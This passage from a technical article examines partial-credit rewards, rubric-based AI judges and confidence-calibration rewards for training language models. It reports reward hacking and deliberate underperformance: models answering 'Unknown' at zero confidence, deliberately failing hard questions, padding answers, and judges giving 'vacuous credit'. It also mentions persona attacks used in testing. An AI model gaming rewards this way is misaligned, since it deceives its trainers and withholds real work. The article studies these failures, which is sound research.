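| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first row, partial credit sped up early progress, but the lead disappeared. The results for 16 attempts are about two points worse with partial credit in every row. The differences are small, but they may mean that partial credit narrowed the range of solutions the models tried, as the theory would predict.

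Li, Liu and colleagues also tried partial credit for the first third of training, followed by a binary reward. With this schedule, the first model scored 40.6 and 57.8, almost the same as with a binary reward throughout. The schedule that rescued Sun and colleagues' model seems to help little when a model can already solve some of its problems.

Their explanation is that the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being right. A crude shortcut can pass most tests, while a program with one small bug may fail many. When no program in a group is fully right, the partly right ones also push the model in different directions, and their effects tend to cancel out. *Beyond Binary* (2026) also argues that simple credit for passing tests can misguide training, and proposes weighting tests by difficulty. Li, Liu and colleagues tested such a weighting and found no improvement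 (40.4 and 55.3). Credit based on the circle of values could have the same fault if the labels next to the right one aren't the ones a model can most easily correct.

### When the near miss resembles the right answer

The theorem assumes that answers don't affect one another, which is unlikely for related values. Shang and colleagues therefore also studied answers that do. They represented each answer by a vector (a list of numbers). When training raises one answer, it also raises answers with vectors pointing in a similar direction and lowers those with vectors pointing the opposite way.

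They reran their example with the same rewards and starting probabilities, but gave the right answer a longer vector, which makes that answer easier to move. The table shows the initial push on each answer, now including the effect of the other answer.

| Right and mediocre answers | Push on right answer | Push on mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed | −0.31 | +0.35 |
| Unrelated | +0.11 | +0.40 |
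| Similar | +0.54 | +0.45 |

When the mediocre answer and the right answer are similar, credit for the mediocre one also makes the right one more likely, and the stall disappears. When they are opposed, the stall gets worse, and for some starting policies it never ends. Shang and colleagues prove the favorable result only for cases where the right answer has the longer vector, but their simulations showed much the same pattern with vectors of equal length.

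However, partial credit can be necessary when the mediocre answer and the right one are extremely similar. A binary reward gives the mediocre answer a low score, which also makes the right one less likely, and the policy may never reach it.

Related values can both reinforce each other and compete. "Power: resources" and "Power: dominance" share a word, and a response that ends in either will probably contain similar reasoning about power. Credit for the near miss reinforces what they share. But once the model has written "Power:", "resources" and "dominance" compete directly. On average, training favors "resources" at that point because it earns more, though a credit of 0.5 halves the pressure compared with a binary reward. If training on one word didn't affect the other, the right label in the 5% and 50% example would gain probability from the start instead of losing it. But the model would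 at first learn that the sentence is about power faster than it learned which kind.

The similarity that matters here is inside the model, and it may not match closeness on the circle. "Face" and "Power: dominance" are equally close to "Power: resources", but "Face" has a different name and calls for different reasoning. Yeste and Rosso's classifier also gives reason to doubt the match, because distance on the circle was only weakly linked to which values it confused. A developer could test this by briefly training a copy of the model to give the near miss, then checking whether the right label has become more or less likely on other sentences.

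### When the group average favors a wrong answer

*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies another way GRPO can encourage near misses. GRPO's baseline is the group's average reward, so a wrong answer gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the average of a bad group.

Suppose four answers to the sanctions sentence earn 1, 0.6, 0 and 0. The average is 0.4, so the near miss has an advantage of +0.2 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Its advantage would be +0.45 in a group without the right answer (0.6, 0, 0 and 0) and −0.3 in a group with three right answers (1, 1, 1 and 0.6). GRPO therefore makes the near miss more likely while the model is weak and less likely once right answers are common, if the model gets that far.

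Garg and colleagues replace the baseline with

baseline = max(correctness threshold, average reward of the group)

With a threshold of 1, the advantages in the first group become:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage with the average (0.4) | Advantage with the threshold (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power: resources | 1 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Power: dominance | 0.6 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Universalism: concern | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |
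| Universalism: concern | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |

The near miss now has a negative advantage, though one smaller in magnitude than the distant error's. This looks like a good solution, because the reward still distinguishes the two mistakes without encouraging either.

However, the advantages of the other answers also affect an answer's probability. Pushing down "Universalism: concern" frees probability for every other label, including the near miss. Suppose the policy's probabilities match the group, at 25%, 25% and 50%. The model calculates its probabilities from scores, and the direct and indirect effects of all four answers on those scores add up to +0.6 for the right label, +0.2 for the near miss and −0.8 for the distant error, with either baseline.

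Li, Liu and colleagues note that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the answer leaves the average update unchanged. When no reward exceeds 1, a threshold of 1 is always the baseline, so the baseline never depends on the answers. Subtracting it does change how much each update depends on which answers the model happened to sample, and that can matter in practice. Lowering the credit for the near miss would prevent the stall in Shang and colleagues' example, but subtracting this baseline wouldn't, because training there uses exact averages.

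Garg and colleagues' experiments used a different task. An 8-billion-parameter model received a question with two proposed solutions, one right and one wrong, and rated its confidence in each as −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward was 1 for clearly preferring the right solution, 0.5 for slightly preferring it, −1 for a tie or for slightly preferring the wrong one, and −2 for clearly preferring the wrong one. The threshold was 0.

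In one early batch under GRPO, 18% of the responses were wrong but had a positive advantage. Garg and colleagues also describe a response that slightly preferred the wrong solution and earned −1. Its group averaged −1.125, so its advantage under GRPO was +0.125. With the clipped baseline, its advantage would have been −1.

The next table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts and the share of questions the model got right at least once in those attempts.

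| Trained on | Tested on | Average, GRPO | Average, CoRPO | At least once, GRPO | At least once, CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Coding | Math | 60.2% | 61.7% | 88.8% | 90.1% |
| Math | Math | 63.0% | 61.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Math | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% | 83.4% | 83.9% |

CoRPO did slightly worse on the kind of problem it trained on and slightly better on the other. Garg and colleagues conclude that it generalizes better, but the test sets had only 157 math and 196 coding questions. The improvement from 88.8% to 90.1% is two questions, and the one from 83.4% to 83.9% is one. These results show that discouraging wrong answers this way did little damage, but they are weak evidence that it helped.

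The choice of scale made a bigger difference. With CoRPO, the model's average accuracy on the kind of problem it trained on was 56% when it rated solutions on the four-point scale and 37% when it rated them from 0 to 10. Garg and colleagues suspect that many small differences in credit gave a weaker training signal. A developer who grades value labels by all nine possible distances on the circle might have the same problem, and could try just three grades, for right answers, near misses and everything else.

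A threshold also requires a reward that scores every right answer above every wrong one. *SEVA*'s reward for reasoning doesn't do this, because it gives about 0.63 to good reasoning that ends in the wrong label and only 0.28 to poor reasoning that ends in the right one. Any threshold low enough to accept the response with the right label also accepts the one with the wrong label.

Garg and colleagues limit their rule to tasks where correctness is objective but the rewards are poorly calibrated. A value label meets the first condition only if the developer treats one annotation as the truth. Suppose the reward is the share of annotators who chose each label, and they split 60/30/10 over "Power: resources", "Security: societal" and "Power: dominance". All three labels would fail a threshold of 1, and "Security: societal" would still fail a threshold of 0.5, though 30% of annotators chose it.

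The problem is worse for the wedding sentence. With a credit of 0.6 for adjacent labels, the compromise answer (neither for nor against tradition) scored higher on average than either of the two labels that most annotators chose, so any threshold low enough to accept those two labels also accepts the compromise.

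## Can AI judges give partial credit reliably?

A program can give partial credit for the sanctions sentence because annotators have labeled it and the circle supplies the distances. If a model writes a paragraph about the values at stake in a hard choice, there is no label to compare it with, and two good answers may share hardly any words. Because a single training step can involve about 2,000 of these paragraphs, developers usually have another language model grade them instead of people. This AI judge either gives one score on a scale, such as 1 to 10, or works through a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts wrote 23,018 such criteria for grading reasoning about 1,000 moral cases.

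### From criteria to one number

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, use the simplest formula. If criterion j is worth up to wⱼ points and the judge awards sⱼ of them,

reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_M) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M)

Suppose a rubric for explanations of the sanctions sentence gives 5 points for naming "Power: resources", 3 for noting that sanctions work through economic resources, and 2 for comparing the chosen value with a neighboring one. An explanation that only names the right value earns 5 of the 10 points, or a reward of 0.5. One that argues carefully for "Power: dominance" and meets the other two criteria also earns 0.5. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) criticizes summed points because very different answers can get the same reward. The developer could prevent this tie by giving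 the correct label more than half of the points.

Closeness between values affects the rubric score only if a criterion mentions it. The developer could reward the near miss by splitting the 5 points, with 3 for naming either kind of power and 2 for naming the right one.

Bhattarai and colleagues argue that a rubric is also less noisy than a single overall score. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, they partly cancel out. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, the variance of the error in the weighted average is 38% of the variance for one criterion. Errors that the judge makes on every criterion don't cancel out.

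Bhattarai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on questions about scientific documents. Its average rubric score on new questions rose from 26.1% to 71.7%, but the same judge scored the answers in both training and testing, a weakness that let padded answers go unnoticed in the emotion-wheel experiment. The model gained an average of 5.1 points on four other question sets, which had fixed answers and needed no judge. The researchers trained the model only once and didn't compare the judge's scores with people's.

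### How much do a judge's scores vary?

In *ODRPO*, Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) measured how consistent a judge is with itself. For each of 1,000 prompts, one language model wrote eight responses, and another rated every response 16 times from 1 to 10. The researchers calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all 16 rounds put the eight responses in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median W was 0.614, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.59 between pairs of rounds. Patel and colleagues think stable training needs a W of at least 0.9.

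The same response could get a 2 in one round and a 10 in another. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they called for the lowest score whenever a response broke a requirement such as factual accuracy. A judge unsure about one fact could switch between the two ends of the scale. Some of the inconsistency may also arise because the eight responses were nearly equal in quality, which would make them hard for even a careful judge to rank.

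As a remedy, Patel and colleagues compare each score with every threshold from 2 to 10, much as the ranked probability score does. A response gets 1 at each threshold its score reaches and 0 at the others. The method then calculates an advantage at every threshold with GRPO's formula and adds up the advantages.

Suppose a judge scores four explanations of the sanctions sentence. All four pass the thresholds up to 3 and none reaches 10, so only the thresholds from 4 to 9 can distinguish them.

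| Answer | Score | GRPO advantage | Each threshold from 4 to 7 | Thresholds 8 and 9, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power: resources | 9 | +1.35 | +1 | +1.73 | +7.46 |
| Power: dominance | 7 | +0.58 | +1 | −0.58 | +2.85 |
| Universalism: concern | 3 | −0.96 | −1 | −0.58 | −5.15 |
| Universalism: concern | 3 | −0.96 | −1 | −0.58 | −5.15 |

If the judge had given the near miss 8 instead of 7, only the advantages at threshold 8 would have changed. Patel and colleagues argue that this stops one noisy score from distorting the whole group's update.

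In this example, though, the method hardly changes anything. Rescaled to the same spread as GRPO's advantages, the totals are +1.38, +0.53 and −0.95. This is because the differences from the average at each threshold add up to the score minus the average score, which is what GRPO uses. The only new step is the separate division at each threshold, which on its own gives extra influence to thresholds that a single response passes or fails. Patel and colleagues counteract this with weights that favor higher thresholds and thresholds passed by about half the group. Even with these weights, the method can't identify which score is wrong. If the judge gave one of the distant errors a 10, that answer would have the largest advantage in the group.

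They trained models with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters and averaged the results across three benchmarks. The weighted versions scored 1.2% to 2.5% higher than GRPO in relative terms (0.481 against 0.469 in the best case). The largest gain they highlight, 14.8%, is over a different method, MaxRL, on one benchmark. MaxRL divides by the average reward instead of the standard deviation.

These gains may not come from handling noise. Using the most common of 16 ratings should remove much of the noise, but it raised MaxRL's win rate in a chat benchmark only from 53.2% to 54.6%. The threshold method reached about 57% with one rating per response, and it kept its lead when both methods used 32 ratings per response.

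### Keeping only the order

The thresholds preserve the size of a miss, because a score of 3 fails four more of them than a score of 7. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) discards the size of a miss by ranking the responses in a group and spacing their advantages evenly from +2 for the best to −2 for the worst. In the example, the advantages would be +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, and the near miss would get +0.67 whether the judge scored it 8 or 4. The two "Universalism: concern" explanations would get different advantages despite their equal scores. Such ties should be rare with the trained reward models that Choi and colleagues used, but common with a judge that gives whole numbers.

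The argument for GOPO is that reward models learn from comparisons, so the order of their scores is more reliable than the gaps between them. In tests on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-5 compared responses from models trained with GOPO and with GRPO. For the largest model, GOPO won 52% to 61% of comparisons in summarization and 46% to 59% in chat, depending on the stage of training and how random the sampling was. It also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps. Some of that speed may come from larger updates, since GOPO's squared advantages average 1.7 times GRPO's in groups of eight.

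A developer loses little by using ranks if they trust a judge to rank a near miss above a distant error but not to measure the gap. The developer of the support service in the earlier example would lose a lot, because they know how much worse one error is than another.

### Credit for content that isn't there

Thresholds and ranks don't help if a judge makes the same mistake every time. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found such a mistake while training a model on medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as satisfied. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit". During training, the reward rose while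 the rubric scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell.

To test how much the judges' credit depended on content, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required. For comparison, they separately had it delete only generic statements from the same responses.

| Training judge | Still credited without the required content | Still credited without generic statements |
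|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Vacuous credit can amount to unplanned partial credit. The judge gives full marks to the remark about regions, which is only close to the question the model should have asked. A judge of value explanations could easily do the same, for example by accepting any mention of power as an explanation of how the sanctions sentence concerns resources.

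Fan and Yoon's correction has the judge give each criterion three scores from 0 to 1: whether the response satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three, so scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8 earn 0.1. They also reword unclear criteria and adjust the weights during training. As a further check, a small model must answer questions about the case using only the response.

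On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with fixed answers, the full method beat GRPO with an unchanged rubric by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points for three models. However, Dr. GRPO, an existing variant of GRPO, came within 2 points of the full method for each model. Removing the evidence checks lowered one model's score on difficult medical conversations from 13.0 to 11.8. Each result comes from a single run, so this 1.2-point difference may be chance.

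### Do judges agree with people?

In the study closest to value judgments, GPT-4o agreed with people almost as much as they agreed with each other. For *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o and three people rated how strongly responses expressed each of ten values. The average correlation was 0.748 between GPT-4o and a person, and 0.760 between two people. Yes-or-no criteria can work well too. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge's verdicts on 664 rubric items matched those of human annotators 89.3% of the time.

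AI judges did much worse at grading legal reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares three AI judges with three people who graded reasoning about human rights cases. The judges were consistent with one another, but even the best had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the human scores. Agreement between judges is therefore a poor substitute for checking them against people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubrics made judges agree more with one another but no more with humans.

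In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), the choice of AI judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores when judges had an exam rubric and the official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less with each other. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the grading scale also matters, with AI judges agreeing best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

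Moral questions rarely have an official answer, and their rubrics can be faulty. Zhu and Lazar (2026) found in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that 44% of *MoReBench*'s human rubrics broke its own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them raised the scores of existing responses by an average of 18.4 points. The judge answers only yes or no for each criterion, so under the original rubrics, a response that made the right moral point in more general terms could have received no credit for it.

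### Training on moral reasoning

An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, gave partial credit for moral reasoning without a judge. For each of their two-option dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the option that fits utilitarianism (producing the most good), deontology (doing one's duty) or virtue ethics (developing good character). An and Du then trained a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on each theory. An answer scored 3 for choosing the same option as Claude, −1 for choosing the other and −3 if its decision was unclear. It also gained 0.3 for each word from a list associated with the theory, up to a total of 2.

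An answer with the wrong choice gets a reward of at most 1, however many keywords it contains, while one with the right choice gets at least 3. But if every answer in a group has the wrong choice, GRPO makes the ones with the most keywords more likely.

On 50 new dilemmas, the alignment score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 for utilitarianism and from 0.207 to 0.657 for deontology. Virtue ethics started at 0.586 and didn't improve. The scores for the three theories always add up to 1, so they measure the model's preference among theories rather than how often it chose correctly. An and Du also picked the best score from each training run using the same 50 dilemmas, which biases the results in the method's favor. There was no run without the keyword credit, so we can't tell whether that credit helped.

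Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used a judge to score models' moral reasoning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. One version of the training rewarded only the game's payoffs, another added a moral reward for actions, and a third added the judge's score, from 0 to 4. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed whether the reasoning was sound, followed deontology and supported the action, with a penalty for gaming the score.

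Singh then tested the models on stories with four possible actions, scored from 0 to 1 for harm, deception and similar faults. Five "persona attacks" added instructions to play a role that rejects ethics, such as a scheming character from *Game of Thrones*. The table shows the main experiment, which used a 27-billion-parameter model, 205 stories and five random seeds. Lower scores are better. For all the trained models in the table, a quarter of the training games also included personas.

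| Training | Score without attack | Average increase under attack | Score with the *Game of Thrones* persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 | 0.280 |
| Random reward from 0 to 4 | 0.062 | 0.168 | 0.282 |
| Moral reward for actions | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.197 |
| Judge's score for reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.167 |

The random reward made almost no difference, so exposure to personas can't explain the improvement. The graded score did only slightly better than the reward for actions, even though just 10 of 3,040 answers qualified for a positive action reward. Singh didn't test the same judge with only pass or fail grades, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of partial credit. In an earlier test with 30 stories, the benefit of moral training was clear only for the largest of three models.

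Singh acknowledges that nobody had validated the judge against human moral judgments, and that the models may have learned the judge's preferences. The earlier test gives some reason for concern, because training on the judge's scores lowered the largest model's accuracy on ETHICS, a benchmark of moral questions with agreed answers, from 78.0% to 66.5%. But the reward for actions, which didn't depend on the judge, also lowered it to 66.5%.

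## Does graded reward make a model's stated confidence more accurate?

People who use a model's value judgments often want to know how likely each one is to be right. A binary reward doesn't teach the model to estimate this. If the model correctly answers "Power: resources", it earns 1 whether it claims to be 30% or 100% sure. Admitting that it doesn't know earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise its expected reward. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this reward measures only accuracy, and predicts that it will produce overconfident models.

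Researchers usually measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model is 90% sure of 100 answers and gets 60 right, and is 50% sure of another 100 and gets 50 right. The gaps are 0.30 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.15. But a low error doesn't guarantee useful confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says "60%" has an error of 0, yet nobody can use its confidence to decide which answers to check.

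### Why honesty pays under RLCR

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). As the first section explained, it subtracts a squared penalty from the binary reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

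p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is smallest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

The squared penalty alone doesn't guarantee the second property. An answer with an honest confidence of 60% receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 receives none. RLCR avoids this by adding 1 to the reward for a correct answer. Damani and colleagues prove that other proper scoring rules also work if the reward for being right is large enough, but no fixed reward is enough for the logarithmic score, because its penalty has no upper limit. With a reward of 1 for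 being right, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 under the logarithmic score, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would do better by scoring 0.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

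| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Binary reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR greatly reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The calibration error of the model trained with a binary reward equals its share of wrong answers on both kinds of test, so it seems to have reported near certainty for almost every answer. The comparison is a little unfair to that model because it wasn't asked to state a confidence until after training.

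Telling that model to analyze its uncertainty first lowered its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Results on mathematics were similar. Accuracy was nearly the same with RLCR (72.7%) as with the binary reward (72.9%), and RLCR had a lower calibration error (0.10 against 0.26). On unrelated questions, the math-trained RLCR model also had a lower calibration error (0.25 against 0.49) but slightly lower accuracy (50.9% against 52.5%), so the accuracy gain in the table may not be typical.

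An error above 0.2 is still large. On unfamiliar kinds of questions, the RLCR model's confidences in different answers to the same question also tended to add up to more than 100%. A developer who trained a model on political speeches and then used it on private messages should expect results closer to these than to the 0.03 error on HotpotQA.

### A comparison of confidence rewards

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares RLCR's reward with several others, mainly on a 3-billion-parameter model. All the models had to state a confidence during training, which makes the comparison with binary reward fairer. The next table covers BigMath, where difficulty depends on how often another model solved the problem, and a version of HotpotQA in which harder questions are missing more of the relevant paragraphs.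 "Penalty only" is the squared penalty without a reward for a correct answer.

| Questions | Accuracy, binary | Accuracy, penalty only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, binary | Calibration error, penalty only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 0.0% | 63.2% | 0.365 | 0.005 | 0.042 |
| HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 0.0% | 41.8% | 0.550 | 0.005 | 0.090 |
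| HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 0.0% | 20.3% | 0.737 | 0.005 | 0.145 |
| BigMath, easy | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.3% | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.092 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5% | 0.0% | 74.8% | 0.238 | 0.005 | 0.051 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 0.0% | 31.2% | 0.664 | 0.005 | 0.193 |

With the penalty alone, accuracy collapsed but calibration looked nearly perfect, because the model learned to exploit the loophole described above by answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The remaining calibration error of 0.005 comes from the scoring, which converted a stated 0 into about 0.005.

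Doubling the penalty while keeping the same reward for being right caused a subtler failure, in which the model could score higher by deliberately failing questions it would probably get wrong. An honest answer earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p, the chance of being right, is below one half. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easy HotpotQA questions, from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hard ones, and from 42.4% to almost zero on DeepMath, a more difficult set of math problems. Developers who add a confidence penalty therefore have to check its size as well as its formula.

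RLCR's calibration error on BigMath was only 0.024 overall, but the model was underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. It was right on 95% of easy questions with an average confidence of 86%, and on 31% of hard questions with an average confidence of 50%. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because a model that can't fully tell easy questions from hard ones will give them confidences that are too similar. A value classifier could have the same problem with common and rare values, so a developer should measure its calibration separately for each value.

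Tan and colleagues also tested rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, which might suit a service where false certainty is dangerous. Under one, a right answer with stated confidence q earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q), so a wrong answer at 99% confidence earns about −3.6. In theory, a model still earns the most on average by giving its most likely answer and stating its confidence honestly. In practice, accuracy on DeepMath was 26.4% with this reward and 40.6% with RLCR's, though the two did about equally well on BigMath.

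### What confidence means when near misses earn credit

In these experiments, every answer was either right or wrong, and Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work. A developer might try to combine the two ideas by replacing c in RLCR's formula with the credit g, which can be anything from 0 to 1:

reward = g − (q − g)²

The following calculations illustrate the incentives this would create, and don't come from a training experiment. If m is the average credit an answer earns, its expected reward is

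m − (variance of the credit) − (q − m)²

The best confidence is therefore m, the expected credit, which is no longer the chance of being right.

Annotators of the wedding sentence split 45/10/45 over A (against tradition), B (neither) and C (for tradition). If adjacent labels earn 0.6 credit, B earns 0.64 on average. The model would learn to answer B with 64% confidence, although only 10% of annotators chose B. That confidence matches the average credit exactly, but a reader who takes it as the chance that B is right will be off by 54 percentage points.

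The squared term also makes B more attractive than it was before:

| Answer | Average credit | Variance of the credit | Expected reward with the best confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 0.51 | 0.226 | 0.284 |
| B | 0.64 | 0.014 | 0.626 |

Adding the squared term increases B's lead from 0.13 to 0.34. B's credit is easy to predict because it is always either 0.6 or 1. A earns 1 or 0 about equally often, so any stated confidence will usually be far from the result. The squared term also lowers the break-even credit, above which B is the best answer, from 0.44 to 0.22. With a credit of 0.3, a graded reward favors A or C without the term and B with it. Even with a 60/10/30 split, where most annotators chose A, the break-even credit falls from 0.63 to 0.41.

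RLCR therefore no longer guarantees that the most likely answer is best, and a model could even do best by giving an answer it has ruled out. Suppose the right label for a sentence is equally likely to be "Achievement" or "Power: resources", and only values one step from the right one earn partial credit, of 0.3. Naming either label earns 0.25 on average after the squared penalty. Naming "Power: dominance", which lies between them on the circle, always earns 0.3 even though it is certain to be wrong.

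A user also can't work out the underlying probabilities from the stated confidence. With an adjacent credit of 0.6, "60% sure" might mean that the answer has a 60% chance of being exactly right and would otherwise be far off, or that it is certainly one step away. The support service needs to know the chance that a writer is in danger, and it can't get that from the stated confidence.

The rule for marking answers also affects calibration tests. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared ways of adjusting a model's confidence in its answers to short factual questions. The adjustments that looked best when answers had to match the reference exactly did worse than the model's original confidence when people judged the same answers. If a user had accepted only answers with at least 50% confidence, the adjustments would have rejected 28.4 more correct answers per 100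 and only 2.8 more wrong ones. A further test found a smaller difference in the same direction. Exact matching could similarly make a value classifier look overconfident about near misses that many readers would accept.

### Reporting "right" and "close" separately

One solution is to have the model state two confidences, one that its answer is exactly right and one that it is right or adjacent. For the wedding sentence, these would be 45% and 55% for A, and 10% and 100% for B. A user can then see that B is a safe compromise that is probably wrong, and can decide how much credit to give for closeness.

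If the developer keeps RLCR's reward and subtracts another squared gap for the second confidence, the compromise again earns a higher reward, this time because its closeness is easier to predict. If the stated confidences are accurate, A earns 0.45² − 0.55 × 0.45 = −0.045, and B earns 0.10² − 0 = 0.01. To prevent this, the developer could use the second penalty to train only the words that state the second confidence, so that it has no direct effect on the choice of answer.

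### Stating a whole distribution

Alternatively, the model can give a probability for every label. Adding the relevant probabilities then gives both confidences, and the model doesn't have to commit to one answer.

*Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward for models that choose from a fixed list. The model samples an option, and its reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that option. Suppose "Power: resources" is right and the model gave it 25%, with 50% for "Power: dominance" and 25% for "Universalism: concern". Sampling the right option gives a reward of 0.75, and sampling the wrong ones gives −0.50 and −0.25, respectively. On average, training with this reward lowers the Brier score, so the best policy is to give each option the probability that it is right. The reward doesn't depend on how close a wrong option is to the right one,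 so a developer who wants to account for closeness could use the kernel score from the earlier section instead.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to questions with too many possible answers to list. The model gives three different answers, each with its own confidence. Its reward is the number of right answers minus the average squared gap between confidence and correctness. The table compares its first answer with that of a model trained to give only one.

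| Task | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, three answers | Calibration error, one answer | Calibration error, three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Programming | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On the medical task, the first answer became less accurate, but the three answers together contained more correct diagnoses than three separate attempts by the other model (0.77 on average against 0.65). On HotpotQA, calibration got much worse. Puri and colleagues found that the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three for only 27% of questions, and training didn't correct this. If the model gave confidences for a complete list of value labels instead, a total of 100% would be correct as long as exactly one label applied.

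A developer could also estimate the distribution by asking the model the same question many times and counting its answers. Ni and colleagues compared this method with stated probabilities in 120 settings. Stated probabilities better predicted how annotators would split, while repeated sampling better predicted the majority label.

### Confidence about facts and confidence about people

Damani et al., Tan et al. and Puri et al. compared models' confidence with an answer key, so their results show whether that confidence matches how often a model is right about a fact or a solution. The studies of SHALA-LLM and of soft-label training by Singh et al. instead measured how closely a model's probabilities match the shares of annotators who chose each label. None of these studies tested whether a model's confidence in a value judgment is calibrated.

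For value judgments, the developer has to decide what counts as the right answer, because that determines how confident the model should be. In the invented example, six of ten annotators labeled the sanctions sentence "Power: resources". If the right answer is the majority label, a model that can predict the vote should be 100% sure. If it is the label of a randomly chosen annotator, the model should be 60% sure. RLCR's reward can train a model to be well calibrated under either definition, but that model would be badly calibrated under the other.

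Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show that improving a classifier's calibration against majority labels can worsen its calibration against individual annotators' labels. They built an artificial dataset in which simulated annotators agreed about two groups of items and split 70/30 over a third. They then adjusted a classifier's confidence by temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all its probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor. Fitting the correction to majority labels reduced the calibration error measured against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error measured against random annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%. Most of the remaining error was in the disputed group.

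Correcting a model's probabilities with the full distribution of annotators' labels gave calibration errors 55% to 87% lower than standard temperature scaling did, measured against random annotators' labels. The tests used four image and text datasets, two with real annotators and two with simulated ones.

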